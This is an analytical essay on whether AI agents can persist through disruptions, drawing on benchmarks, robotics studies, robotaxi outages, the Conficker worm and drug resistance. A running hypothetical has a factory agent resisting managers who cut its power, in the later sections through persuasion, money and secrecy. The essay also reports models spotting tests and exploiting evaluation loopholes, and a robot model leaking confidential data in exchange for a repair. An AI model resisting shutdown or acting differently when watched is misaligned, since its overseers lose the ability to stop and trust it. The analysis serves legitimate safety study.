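The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer and "cannot reliably deal with unexpected inputs". Even a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task. A panel with members from over 30 countries advised on the report, which also said most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not independently complete projects lasting several days. In software development, it reported that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take people just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take people 25 minutes.

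Those two figures were already becoming dated. They match GPT-5, which METR had added to its results in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon of at least 16 hours reached the limit of METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results from a new set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report from The Information, the main finding is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour working week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

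The newer results contradict the strongest reading of the February statement, that any unexpected error could derail an agent. Such an agent would rarely finish a week's programming, because programmers deal with unexpected errors constantly. The weaker reading still holds, since an agent with a 40-hour horizon fails half of its 40-hour tasks. And if the new tasks are anything like the old ones, nobody in them is trying to make the agent fail. A horizon is also an average over tasks that METR chose without looking for one agent's weak points. KataGo had an excellent average too, but it lost to opponents that exploited its weak points.

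Reliability has improved along with average performance, but from a much lower level. In METR's 2025 study, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, a difference within the margin of error. If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape while an agent's 50% horizon grows from two hours to 16, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from about 64% to 92%. Even at 92%, an agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, would succeed less than half the time.

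### Where nobody can check the answer

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have made rapid progress in mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers, so training can reward the right ones. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because the value of that choice may take years to become clear.

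Many responses to disruptions are also hard to check. When the flood closes the factory's road, the agent can quickly verify that a barge has the right capacity, but it is much harder to tell whether hiring the barge is better than closing for two weeks of maintenance. This may remain unclear even afterwards. METR's result is therefore compatible with an agent that is excellent at carrying out repairs but mediocre at deciding what to repair. It is weaker evidence that the agent would fail to persist, since a mediocre choice may still keep the factory open.

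*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports internal OpenAI figures on how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. The agents now complete by themselves 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models, but only 29% of jobs building environments to train or test models in.

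These rates look far too low for agents with a horizon of a working week. On METR's curve, with $\beta=0.86$, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because answers have to be marked automatically.

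Part of the gap may arise because METR measures the time a newcomer needs, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own experienced staff. On five real problems from METR's own software, METR's contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a three-hour task at OpenAI might be a 15- to 54-hour task on METR's scale. The same agent would then complete between 44% and 70% of such tasks, a range that includes OpenAI's 46%. For six-hour tasks, the range would be 30% to 56%, which includes OpenAI's 35%. Five problems are very little evidence for a conversion, and OpenAI's staff may not have been using the model with the 40-hour horizon. But the two sets of figures don't clearly contradict each other.

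Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which a fixed conversion between units can't explain. He finds that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. On METR's curve, a rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon more than tripled, and if that took seven months, it doubled about every four months. Both findings could be true if agents got better at difficult tasks but kept failing at some easy ones for the same reasons as before. However, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the kinds of task they give to agents as the models improved, which could have distorted either trend.

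If Naam is right, a factory owner may find that an agent that completes impressive week-long projects still mishandles routine orders too often to be left unsupervised. A resourceful agent that makes frequent small mistakes needs either spare time to fix them or people to fix them for it, and any of those people can also stop it.

### A business that has to last

METR's tasks end when the agent hands in its work. Running a business has no such endpoint, because an order placed in spring affects the cash and stock available in summer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep going in these conditions by having it run a simulated vending machine, where it buys stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each job is very simple, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the job was too hard. The test is meant to isolate the ability to stay coherent over long periods,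 which OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had suggested AI systems lacked.

Performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. Even the models that usually made a profit had runs that went badly wrong. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or got caught in loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

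In these runs, the agents caused much of the disruption themselves. For example, an agent that expects a delivery on Wednesday, when the supplier promised it for Thursday, has to deal with an empty machine. It loses a day's sales if it works out what happened, but may lose everything if it concludes that its business has collapsed. General knowledge doesn't protect it from this error and may even make it more likely, since a simpler system such as a thermostat doesn't try to explain setbacks and so can't explain them wrongly. This is the best evidence in the early tests that broad competence and persistence are separate abilities.

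*Vending-Bench 2*, which the company Andon Labs released later in 2025, extends the simulation to a full year and adds delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers, so the agent faces both failures and opponents. A supplier who lies about a price will respond to what the agent writes, and an agent that accepts every first offer will run out of money. But while the supplier wants a higher price, it also wants the business to survive so that it can keep selling to the agent. The managers who want to cut the factory's power, by contrast, gain nothing from the factory staying open.

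In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents each run one machine. An agent's rivals can respond to its prices and may be as capable as it is, so they are more varied opponents than a simulated supplier. Still, a rival wins by earning more money and has no incentive to keep the agent running or to stop it.

Researchers have since built many similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents operate vending machines at several sites, lists others that simulate a supermarket, a single online shop, or up to four online shops with a shared warehouse. It also points to a weakness in scoring agents only on the final result. Suppose two agents both end the year with $5,000, but one lost its main supplier in April and found another, while the other had the same supplier all year. Only the first has shown that it can recover, but both get the same score. Some newer tests therefore trace gains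 and losses back to particular actions. To test persistence, it would be even better to run two copies of an agent through the same year, one with the loss of the supplier and one without, and compare the results.

### Conditions that change during the task

Gaia2, which Meta released in 2025, tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated applications where events continue while the agent works. A reply may arrive halfway through a task and change what the user needs. Some scenarios have strict deadlines, and others include faulty tools or irrelevant events. The best model at the time, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting, completed 42% of the tasks at the first attempt but did badly when time was short. Thinking for longer helps on a static problem but is a disadvantage when the situation changes in the meantime. The test includes unforeseen events, but no opponent arranges them to cause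 the most trouble.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton group including Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tested 14 models on two benchmarks, measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from average success. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

This is compatible with METR's finding that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR measures how often a model succeeds when given the same instructions in the same surroundings each time. An agent can improve on that measure while remaining sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request. In the factory, such an agent might handle a burst pipe correctly every time the alarm reads "pressure loss", but overlook it when a night watchman writes that there is water on the floor.

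One possible source of this weakness, described in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026), is that models often fail to revise all the beliefs that a new fact affects. When the flood closes the road, the agent has to change its expectations about deliveries, stocks and promises to customers, but keep what it knows about the pumps. The paper cites a test called Belief-R, in which models that were better at changing a conclusion were often worse at keeping one that still held. It also notes that most agents keep their long-term memory in external stores, so an agent may record the flood in one file and go on planning from another.

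The survey concludes that current systems remain fundamentally reactive and depend heavily on goals and workflows that people supply. That is too sweeping for the best current agents, which could hardly complete a week's work by reacting to one prompt at a time. The conclusion also draws on studies of many generations of models. The survey is more useful as a list of things to test, because a time horizon doesn't show whether a failed agent forgot its goal, kept acting on an outdated belief or wrote bad code.

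### A network with nobody guarding it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents on attacking a simulated company network. In a real attack, people would try to stop them. The attack takes 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. In April 2026, an agent completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the figure was 6 of 10.

If each step had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need about a 98.4% chance at each step to finish all 32 in 60% of attempts, and about 96.3% to finish in 30%. These figures count success after any recovery, since an agent can fail at a step, look for another approach and continue. They are high for a task in which the agent has to discover much of the situation. The difference between the two months may be due to chance. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, the second ten would include six or more of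 them about 18% of the time.

AISI points out that its network has no active defenders. Real companies have people and software that watch for intruders and can disconnect a machine, change a password or lock an account during an attack. The simulated network has obstacles designed to resist attack, but they don't respond to what the agent does.

Even weak defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose they had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and could end the attack whenever they noticed one. An attacker would then go unnoticed in only $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of attempts. If it would otherwise finish 60% of the time, its overall chance would fall to about 12%. This assumes that the attacker behaves exactly as it did without defenders. An agent might anticipate them and take fewer or less conspicuous steps, or find its way back in after they removed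 it, but a test on an undefended network can't measure either ability.

An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An agent that recognises a simulated power cut as a test may allow it when it would have resisted a real one, or may resist it as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. A test of how an agent handles opposition would need defenders who adapt, several attempts on each side, and surroundings realistic enough that the agent has no reason to treat the contest as a game.

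## Experiments with physical breakdowns

Physical breakdowns leave an agent less room to guess at a repair before reading the instructions, because mistakes are harder to undo. A software agent whose repair makes a program worse can usually restore the old version and try again, but a pump that runs dry may be ruined, and a robot that drives off a step stays at the bottom until someone picks it up.

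### A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults

A narrow system gave one of the earliest good demonstrations of physical recovery. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1, then millions of miles from Earth, as JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) recounts. Engineers normally sent a spacecraft a timed list of commands for each activity. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how it pursued them:

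1. A planner searches for a schedule of tasks that achieves the goals within known constraints. For example, the camera has to point at an asteroid to photograph it.
2. A program called the executive breaks each task into commands and sends them.
3. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compares the commands and the sensor readings with a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails.
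4. If a component has failed, Livingstone searches the same model for a repair or workaround that lets the plan continue.
5. If that doesn't work, the executive puts the spacecraft into a safe state and asks the planner for a new plan.

The program diagnoses faults by elimination. Suppose a factory's pump and its pressure gauge might each be broken. The gauge reads zero, but a reliable meter further along shows water flowing. A broken pump would produce no flow, so the pump works. A working gauge would then show some pressure, so the gauge must be broken. Ten such components have 1,024 combinations of working and broken parts, but the engineers only have to describe the ten components, and the program can then identify combinations that nobody listed.

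The ground team tested Remote Agent with simulated failures that looked real to it. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes one in which the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The existing plan required the camera to be off, so Remote Agent made a new plan that left it on. The journalist McHale reports that Remote Agent also recognised when a sensor had failed rather than the device it was monitoring, and that it switched to other thrusters when one seemed to be stuck off.

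These results count against the claim that all narrow systems lack problem-solving competence, because Remote Agent found plans that nobody had supplied. But its makers had described the components and how they could fail, tested the diagnosis program on hundreds of the most likely failures, and chosen which failures to simulate in flight. The reasoning methods would work on another spacecraft, as Bernard and colleagues point out, but each mission would need a new model.

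The ground tests also showed that the planner depended partly on spare time in the schedule. Engineers had to compress a six-day test into two days, which removed the gaps between activities. The planner then had to undo earlier choices more often, and it sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. The team redesigned the two-day test to avoid the worst conflicts, after which Nayak and colleagues estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times.

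### Surprises in flight

The flight produced three unplanned problems. In the first, which did no harm, the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the one used on the ground, so the planner had to solve a slightly different problem, and it did.

On the second morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when it should have. Two processes in the executive had run in an unlucky order, and each was waiting for the other. The same processes had run thousands of times on the ground without getting stuck. The engineers queried the program, stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met, and found the cause by late afternoon. They wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to install it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the engineers spent about ten hours designing and testing a six-hour experiment covering the remaining objectives.

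During that experiment, other software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was no longer accurate. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and the program met its remaining objectives.

Remote Agent therefore handled the failures its makers had chosen much better than the ones they hadn't. A better model of the spacecraft would not have prevented the deadlock, because the fault was in the executive, the component that would have had to request a repair. People on the ground supplied the general problem-solving competence. A current coding agent might find such a bug quickly, but general competence would not help an agent whose own software had frozen. A second program or a person would have to restart it.

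### When the right tool is the wrong object

Switching to spare thrusters uses them as intended, but some problems can only be solved by using objects in ways nobody intended. Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz named these "MacGyver problems" in 2018, after a resourceful television hero. Suppose a factory's cooling pump has failed, no spare is available, and a fire engine with a powerful pump is parked in the yard. If the scheduler's model lists the fire engine only as safety equipment, the scheduler will not find a plan that connects it to the cooling loop, however long it searches.

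A language model has a clear advantage here because its training text covers fire engines, pumps and hoses. It could propose the connection even if nobody had included it in a model of the factory. But the couplings may not fit, the pressure may burst a pipe, and the water may contain grit. A plan that ignores these problems can read just as well as one that works, so somebody has to check it by measurement or trial before the factory can rely on it.

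Robots make this gap between a good description and a good result easy to see. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot through an office, with a crosshair drawn on the camera image. The model recognised a small trash can, reasoned that it was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. One of the robot's legs caught on the can and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. In another run, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. Both models identified the right object but misjudged where it was.

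### Passing the butter

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench 2, tested this kind of practical judgement without requiring dexterity in *Butter-Bench*. Their robot has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. A language model receives images and a map, chooses an action such as driving forward or sending a message, and then receives the result. Five tasks test parts of a delivery, and the sixth is to "pass the butter" from start to finish.

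The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people who steered the same robot remotely with the same tools averaged 95%, although they didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance.

In one task with a simple disruption, the robot had to bring butter to someone who had left the desk marked on the map. To pass, it only had to notice the person's absence and either ask where they were or keep looking. Six models made five attempts each and failed all 30, while the human operators always succeeded. The models were also poor at waiting for someone to take the butter. Grok 4, for example, announced its delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later.

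Successes could be misleading too. In a task that required the robot to reach the kitchen in several short moves, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts. But the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls. After repeated failures, the robot sometimes drifted around a corner until it was close enough to finish. A purely behavioural standard would count this as persistence, because the robot reached its goal despite obstacles, even though it had not worked out a route.

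The best-known episode happened during development, when the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock malfunctioned. The software told an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to dock. The model first responded sensibly, reporting the error and the battery level, suggesting that someone check the dock's power and move the robot closer, and asking whether to try again. The software kept repeating the instruction, and after more than 20 rounds the model was producing pages of jokes about existential crises, including a musical about docking.

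The model failed to stay coherent, as models did in Vending-Bench, but the episode is weaker evidence that it couldn't solve the original problem, since it had no way to repair the dock and was right to ask for help. A better agent might have saved power by ending its attempts and waiting for a person. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the breakdown in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

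All the models tested in Butter-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark used only five attempts per task, one robot and one building, so it can't rank them precisely. But the gap between the best model's 40% and the human average of 95% is too large for a few unlucky runs to explain. It is also consistent with the February 2026 safety report, in which Bengio and colleagues concluded that general-purpose systems struggle with physical space and with recovering from basic errors.

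### Controlling a body

The study by Berman and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers newer models and many more tasks. Anthropic published the study and Anthropic's models did well in it, so it isn't an independent comparison, though it also reports many of those models' failures.

In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal it could see, but invisible walls blocked the direct path. The task tests little besides the ability to get around an unexpected obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15%, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. However, Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting a turn that had stopped short. Skill at one kind of recovery therefore doesn't guarantee skill at another, even for the same model controlling the same body.

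Recovering from falls was even harder. No model got a simulated humanoid robot back on its feet after a collapse. Some models could stand a four-legged robot up from a crouch, but Opus 4.6 never succeeded in trials where the robot could also start on its back. The models failed even though the simulator paused while they chose each command. Controlling such a robot directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one.

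Models can avoid this limit by leaving the details to a specialised controller. Berman and colleagues tried this with a robotic arm and simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When language models moved the arm themselves, they completed at most 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added MolmoAct, a model trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed.

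On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse with any of the language models supervising it than it did alone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview overruled MolmoAct too often, including when MolmoAct's proposals would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, several of the combined systems did better, and the one supervised by Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

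Whether a general supervisor improves persistence therefore depends on how often something new happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialised controller completes 90% of familiar tasks and no new ones, while the combined system completes 80% and 30%. If a share $f$ of tasks is new, the combined system does better when

$$0.8(1-f)+0.3f>0.9(1-f)$$

which means $f$ has to exceed one quarter. In a factory where only one job in 50 is new, the owners would get more done by leaving the specialised controller alone, unless the rare new jobs were also the ones that could close the factory. A supervisor that intervened only in those cases would be better than either, but it would need to recognise them. The newer Claude models had begun to do this. Opus 4.5 and its successors deferred much less to MolmoAct on the tasks it could not do.

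Simple measurements also helped the models. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could point a cursor at part of the image to learn what object was there and how far away it was. A compass improved navigation for every model, while extra computation for reasoning made little difference to most. Some failures that look like poor problem-solving may therefore come from poor information about where things are, which engineers can improve with a cheap sensor.

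Practice also helped, mostly over short periods. On simple control tasks, newer models did about as well as older ones on their first attempts but improved more on later ones. Mythos Preview needed only one practice run to do well on an easy course that the robot had to walk without a camera, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a harder course, even after 20 practice runs. The researchers also reset the simulated robot between attempts at balancing, which would not be possible for a robot that had fallen in a flooded pump room.

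### Robots trained to move

Robotics companies train general models directly on robot data, and much of the evidence about these models comes from the companies themselves. Physical Intelligence's April 2026 announcement, *π0.7*, reports that the model of that name could use kitchen appliances that were new to it and fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. The company describes this as recombining skills from different tasks, which an agent also needs to do when its usual method stops working.

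However, people may supply some of the problem-solving. In an early experiment with an air fryer, π0.7's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*. The robot evidently already had the necessary movements but rarely combined them correctly without better instructions. In a breakdown, it might need instructions from someone who already knew what to do.

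*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an outside review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports mixed results overall but many cases of robots recovering from small disturbances. In an unedited video, a humanoid robot made by Figure sorted packages for an hour and recovered from difficulties without long failures. Skild AI's model can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 kept working despite physical disturbances.

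These are quick corrections within a familiar task. Robots much more rarely carried a skill over to new objects, places or tasks, and Rivière and Denain warn readers not to assume that a robot can do this unless a demonstration shows it. The tasks closest to repair work were among the least developed. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, a robot positioned planks for a simple shelf while a person drove in every screw.

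Google's newer model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, handles interruptions in another way. Announced in July 2026, it plans a robot's actions and supervises a separate model that controls the robot's movements. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that, in the company's own tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. The robot kept its goal through the interruption and didn't try to remove the person. It would presumably stay stopped for as long as someone stood nearby, so it can persist through a brief interruption while remaining easy to stop.

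### Borrowed hands

A general-purpose agent may not need a robot to repair a pump, since it can call a mechanic. The mechanic has hands, tools and years of experience, and can see that the couplings on the fire engine don't fit. If the agent can pay and someone will take the job, most of the robots' failures with grippers and stairs no longer matter.

Robots with no lasting damage already rely on people in this way. According to Rivière and Denain, Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows items in warehouses, calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Physical Intelligence has published a partner's account of robots that use its models to pack orders, with a remote team stepping in when necessary. Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether its model can tell when a task is impossible and ask for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a separate skill, and a narrow system can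 have it too if its makers give it an alarm and a list of phone numbers.

But a helper can fix only what the agent notices and describes well enough. Suppose the agent notices 90% of faults, gives the mechanic a usable account of 90% of those, and the mechanic repairs 95% of the faults in that group. Then the share that gets repaired is

$$0.9\times0.9\times0.95\approx0.77$$

so 23 faults in 100 remain. A better mechanic could bring that down only to 19. Butter-Bench suggests that the agent's side of this arrangement can be weak. Models didn't notice that a person had moved and left before anyone confirmed a delivery. Google's Gemini ER 1.5 had the opposite problem. It asked so many unnecessary questions that it failed three of its five attempts at the full butter delivery.

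Help also takes time. The robot with the broken dock needed help before its battery ran out, and a flood that stops deliveries may also keep the mechanic from coming. Nobody could visit Deep Space 1, so the engineers could help only with faults they could diagnose and work around by radio.

An agent that relies on people for repairs also gives them influence over it, because they can attach conditions to the repairs. In one Butter-Bench experiment, researchers made models believe that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from an office. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, though it may not have understood that the screen was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was. Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so the low battery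 may have made no difference.

This matters most when the disruption is a countermeasure. The mechanic who repairs the pump in March works for the same managers who cut the power in September, and they can tell him not to restore it. The agent could hire an outside electrician, but it would have to pay him from an account the managers hadn't frozen, get him past the gate, and give him a reason to do the work even if he phoned the owners. The manual work is then the easy part, and the agent's chances depend on persuasion, money and secrecy. An agent that acted against people in general would have the same problem on a larger scale, since it would still depend on human industry for parts and power.

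## What narrow and general systems have done in use

Driverless taxis already depend on people for help, much as the factory agent would depend on its mechanic. The cars are narrow systems because they only drive, but they work on public streets, where no fixed set of rules limits what can happen to them. In San Francisco, protesters and a power cut have both stopped driverless cars.

### Cones and dark traffic lights

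In July 2023, members of a group called Safe Street Rebel rode around San Francisco at night, looking for driverless taxis and putting orange traffic cones on their hoods. The cars stopped and stayed where they were. An organiser told NPR, in a report on KQED's site, that the group liked the image of a common cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars of investment. A Mission Local reporter went out with four members who met at about 9:30 p.m. and had found their third car by 10:40.

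A car disabled by a cone was stuck until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. LAist reports that the two companies involved, Waymo and Cruise, did not answer NPR's question about why the cones worked. Their engineers may have preferred a car that stops when something unexpected is on its hood, since the object might be a person. If so, the car did what they intended. Even a perfect understanding of the problem would not have enabled the car to lift the cone off, whereas a human driver could get out and do it. The cones are therefore weak evidence about the cars' ability to solve problems, and better evidence of how little effort a countermeasure can take, since a protester can reuse the same cone while the company has to send a technician each time.

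The protesters stopped individual cars but not the service. Cruise said it ran 300 cars in the city at night, so a dozen cones would have idled 4% of them. State regulators, whom the group had hoped to influence, voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours. After a Cruise car then collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made the company halve its fleet. A driverless car cannot respond to a decision about permits, so any response has to come from the company.

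The power cut on 20 December 2025 was a failure, not a countermeasure. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity. Traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections without crossing, and others stopped in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service.

Before the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's engineers had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff for a "confirmation check". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the outage caused a sudden rise in these requests and that the staff fell behind.

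This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If an outage raises the number to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes for an answer. Every waiting car may also block others. According to the website of Stanford CIS, a law school centre for internet and society, some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

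The earlier repair calculation assumed that the mechanic's chance of fixing one fault didn't depend on how many others there were. In the outage, a single cause produced all the requests at once and also affected the link between the cars and the people who could help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed along with the traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

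Waymo's count of 7,000 successful crossings doesn't establish how reliable the cars were, because reliability also depends on the number of failed crossings. One failure for every hundred successes would have meant about 70 stopped cars. But the count suggests that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. Many of them failed because they were programmed to request confirmation before crossing, and they would probably have done better by applying their rule for dark signals without it.

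O'Kane (2025) reported in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* that, within days of the blackout, Waymo announced a software update to make its cars cross disabled lights "more decisively" during power cuts. The engineers had worked out the response after the event, and the cars would only have to carry it out. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. KataGo's developers had a similar difficulty when they trained it against one kind of ring and it then lost to another.

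### A worm without its authors

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It began to spread among Windows computers in late 2008 and was meant to give its authors a botnet, a large group of infected machines that they could command remotely. Each copy checked a changing list of internet addresses for orders. Security companies, Microsoft and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to block those addresses before Conficker's authors could use them.

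Blocking is hard because the defenders must succeed nearly every time. If the worm tries 100 addresses in a day, and the defenders have an independent 99% chance of blocking each one, the chance that at least one stays open is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Conficker's authors also responded to the blocking by releasing new versions. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a chronology by the body that coordinates internet addresses, records one in February and March 2009 that used addresses more aggressively and allowed infected machines to communicate directly with one another. Another version became active in April on machines that were already infected, then removed itself in May but left the direct network in place. Microsoft had by then offered a reward of $250,000.

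*Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that the defenders eventually prevented the worm's authors from using it to command the infected machines. But the defenders couldn't get the machines cleaned, and millions were still infected in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). They also never identified who was responsible, which iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists as another failure.

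While Conficker's creators could still reach the worm, they did the problem-solving. They saw what the defenders were doing, found a way around it and sent out new code. The worm did not have to diagnose why an address had stopped working. Crediting the worm itself with adapting would make a narrow program look much more capable than it was.

The authors' ingenuity cannot explain why the worm survived after they lost contact, however. It survived because there were so many copies, and many owners didn't know that their machines were infected or didn't repair them. If a clean-up removed 99.9% of five million copies, 5,000 would remain, and each could infect another unprotected machine. In a simple model, a worm with $N$ copies changes at a rate of

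$$(b-c)N$$

where $b$ is the rate at which each copy produces new ones and $c$ is the rate at which people remove each copy. The worm spreads as long as $b$ is greater than $c$, even if it never does anything new. When $b$ is slightly smaller, it can still take years to disappear.

Whether Conficker persisted depends on which goal is meant. It remained on computers despite an organised effort against it by capable people, but it could no longer carry out its authors' orders once the defenders had cut the connection. Similarly, a factory scheduler with copies on 1,000 office computers might be very hard to delete, but it would have nothing to schedule after the managers cut the power to the factory's machines.

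### Resistance without foresight

Bacteria and viruses adapt to countermeasures after they have begun to spread, without outside updates. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück investigated how this happens. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a small number of cells, and then exposed each culture to a virus that kills bacteria. If the virus had caused the resistance, all the cultures should have had roughly similar numbers of survivors. Instead, many had few or none, while some had a great many. Chance mutations that occurred before the bacteria met the virus would produce this pattern, because an early mutation has time to spread to many descendants.

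The same process makes some infections resistant to drugs, without any bacterium foreseeing a drug or working out how to deal with it. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from a drug, and a patient has a billion bacteria. On average, about ten of them will be resistant before the patient takes the first pill. The chance that none are is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. The drug kills nearly all the others, and the survivors multiply.

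People can use foresight against this process. If resistance to a second drug requires a different, independent mutation, only one bacterium in $10^{16}$ is resistant to both drugs, and only about one such patient in ten million would have even one of these bacteria. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If they gave the drugs one after another, the bacteria could become resistant to each in turn. Selection also fails sometimes. Smallpox had infected people for many centuries, but a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it by 1980. It helped that the virus had no animal host in which to survive.

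Pathogens are a problem for the argument that narrow systems can't persist against intelligent opponents because they lack problem-solving competence. A single bacterium has no such competence, but a large population that mutates and reproduces might. If the population counts as solving problems, then an extremely narrow system can have this competence. If it doesn't, then persisting against intelligent opponents doesn't always require it.

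The defender can still keep a more limited version of the claim, because selection works only when there are many copies that vary. It can still work when nearly all of them fail, but a factory agent that exists as one copy and gets one attempt to deal with the power cut can't rely on selection.

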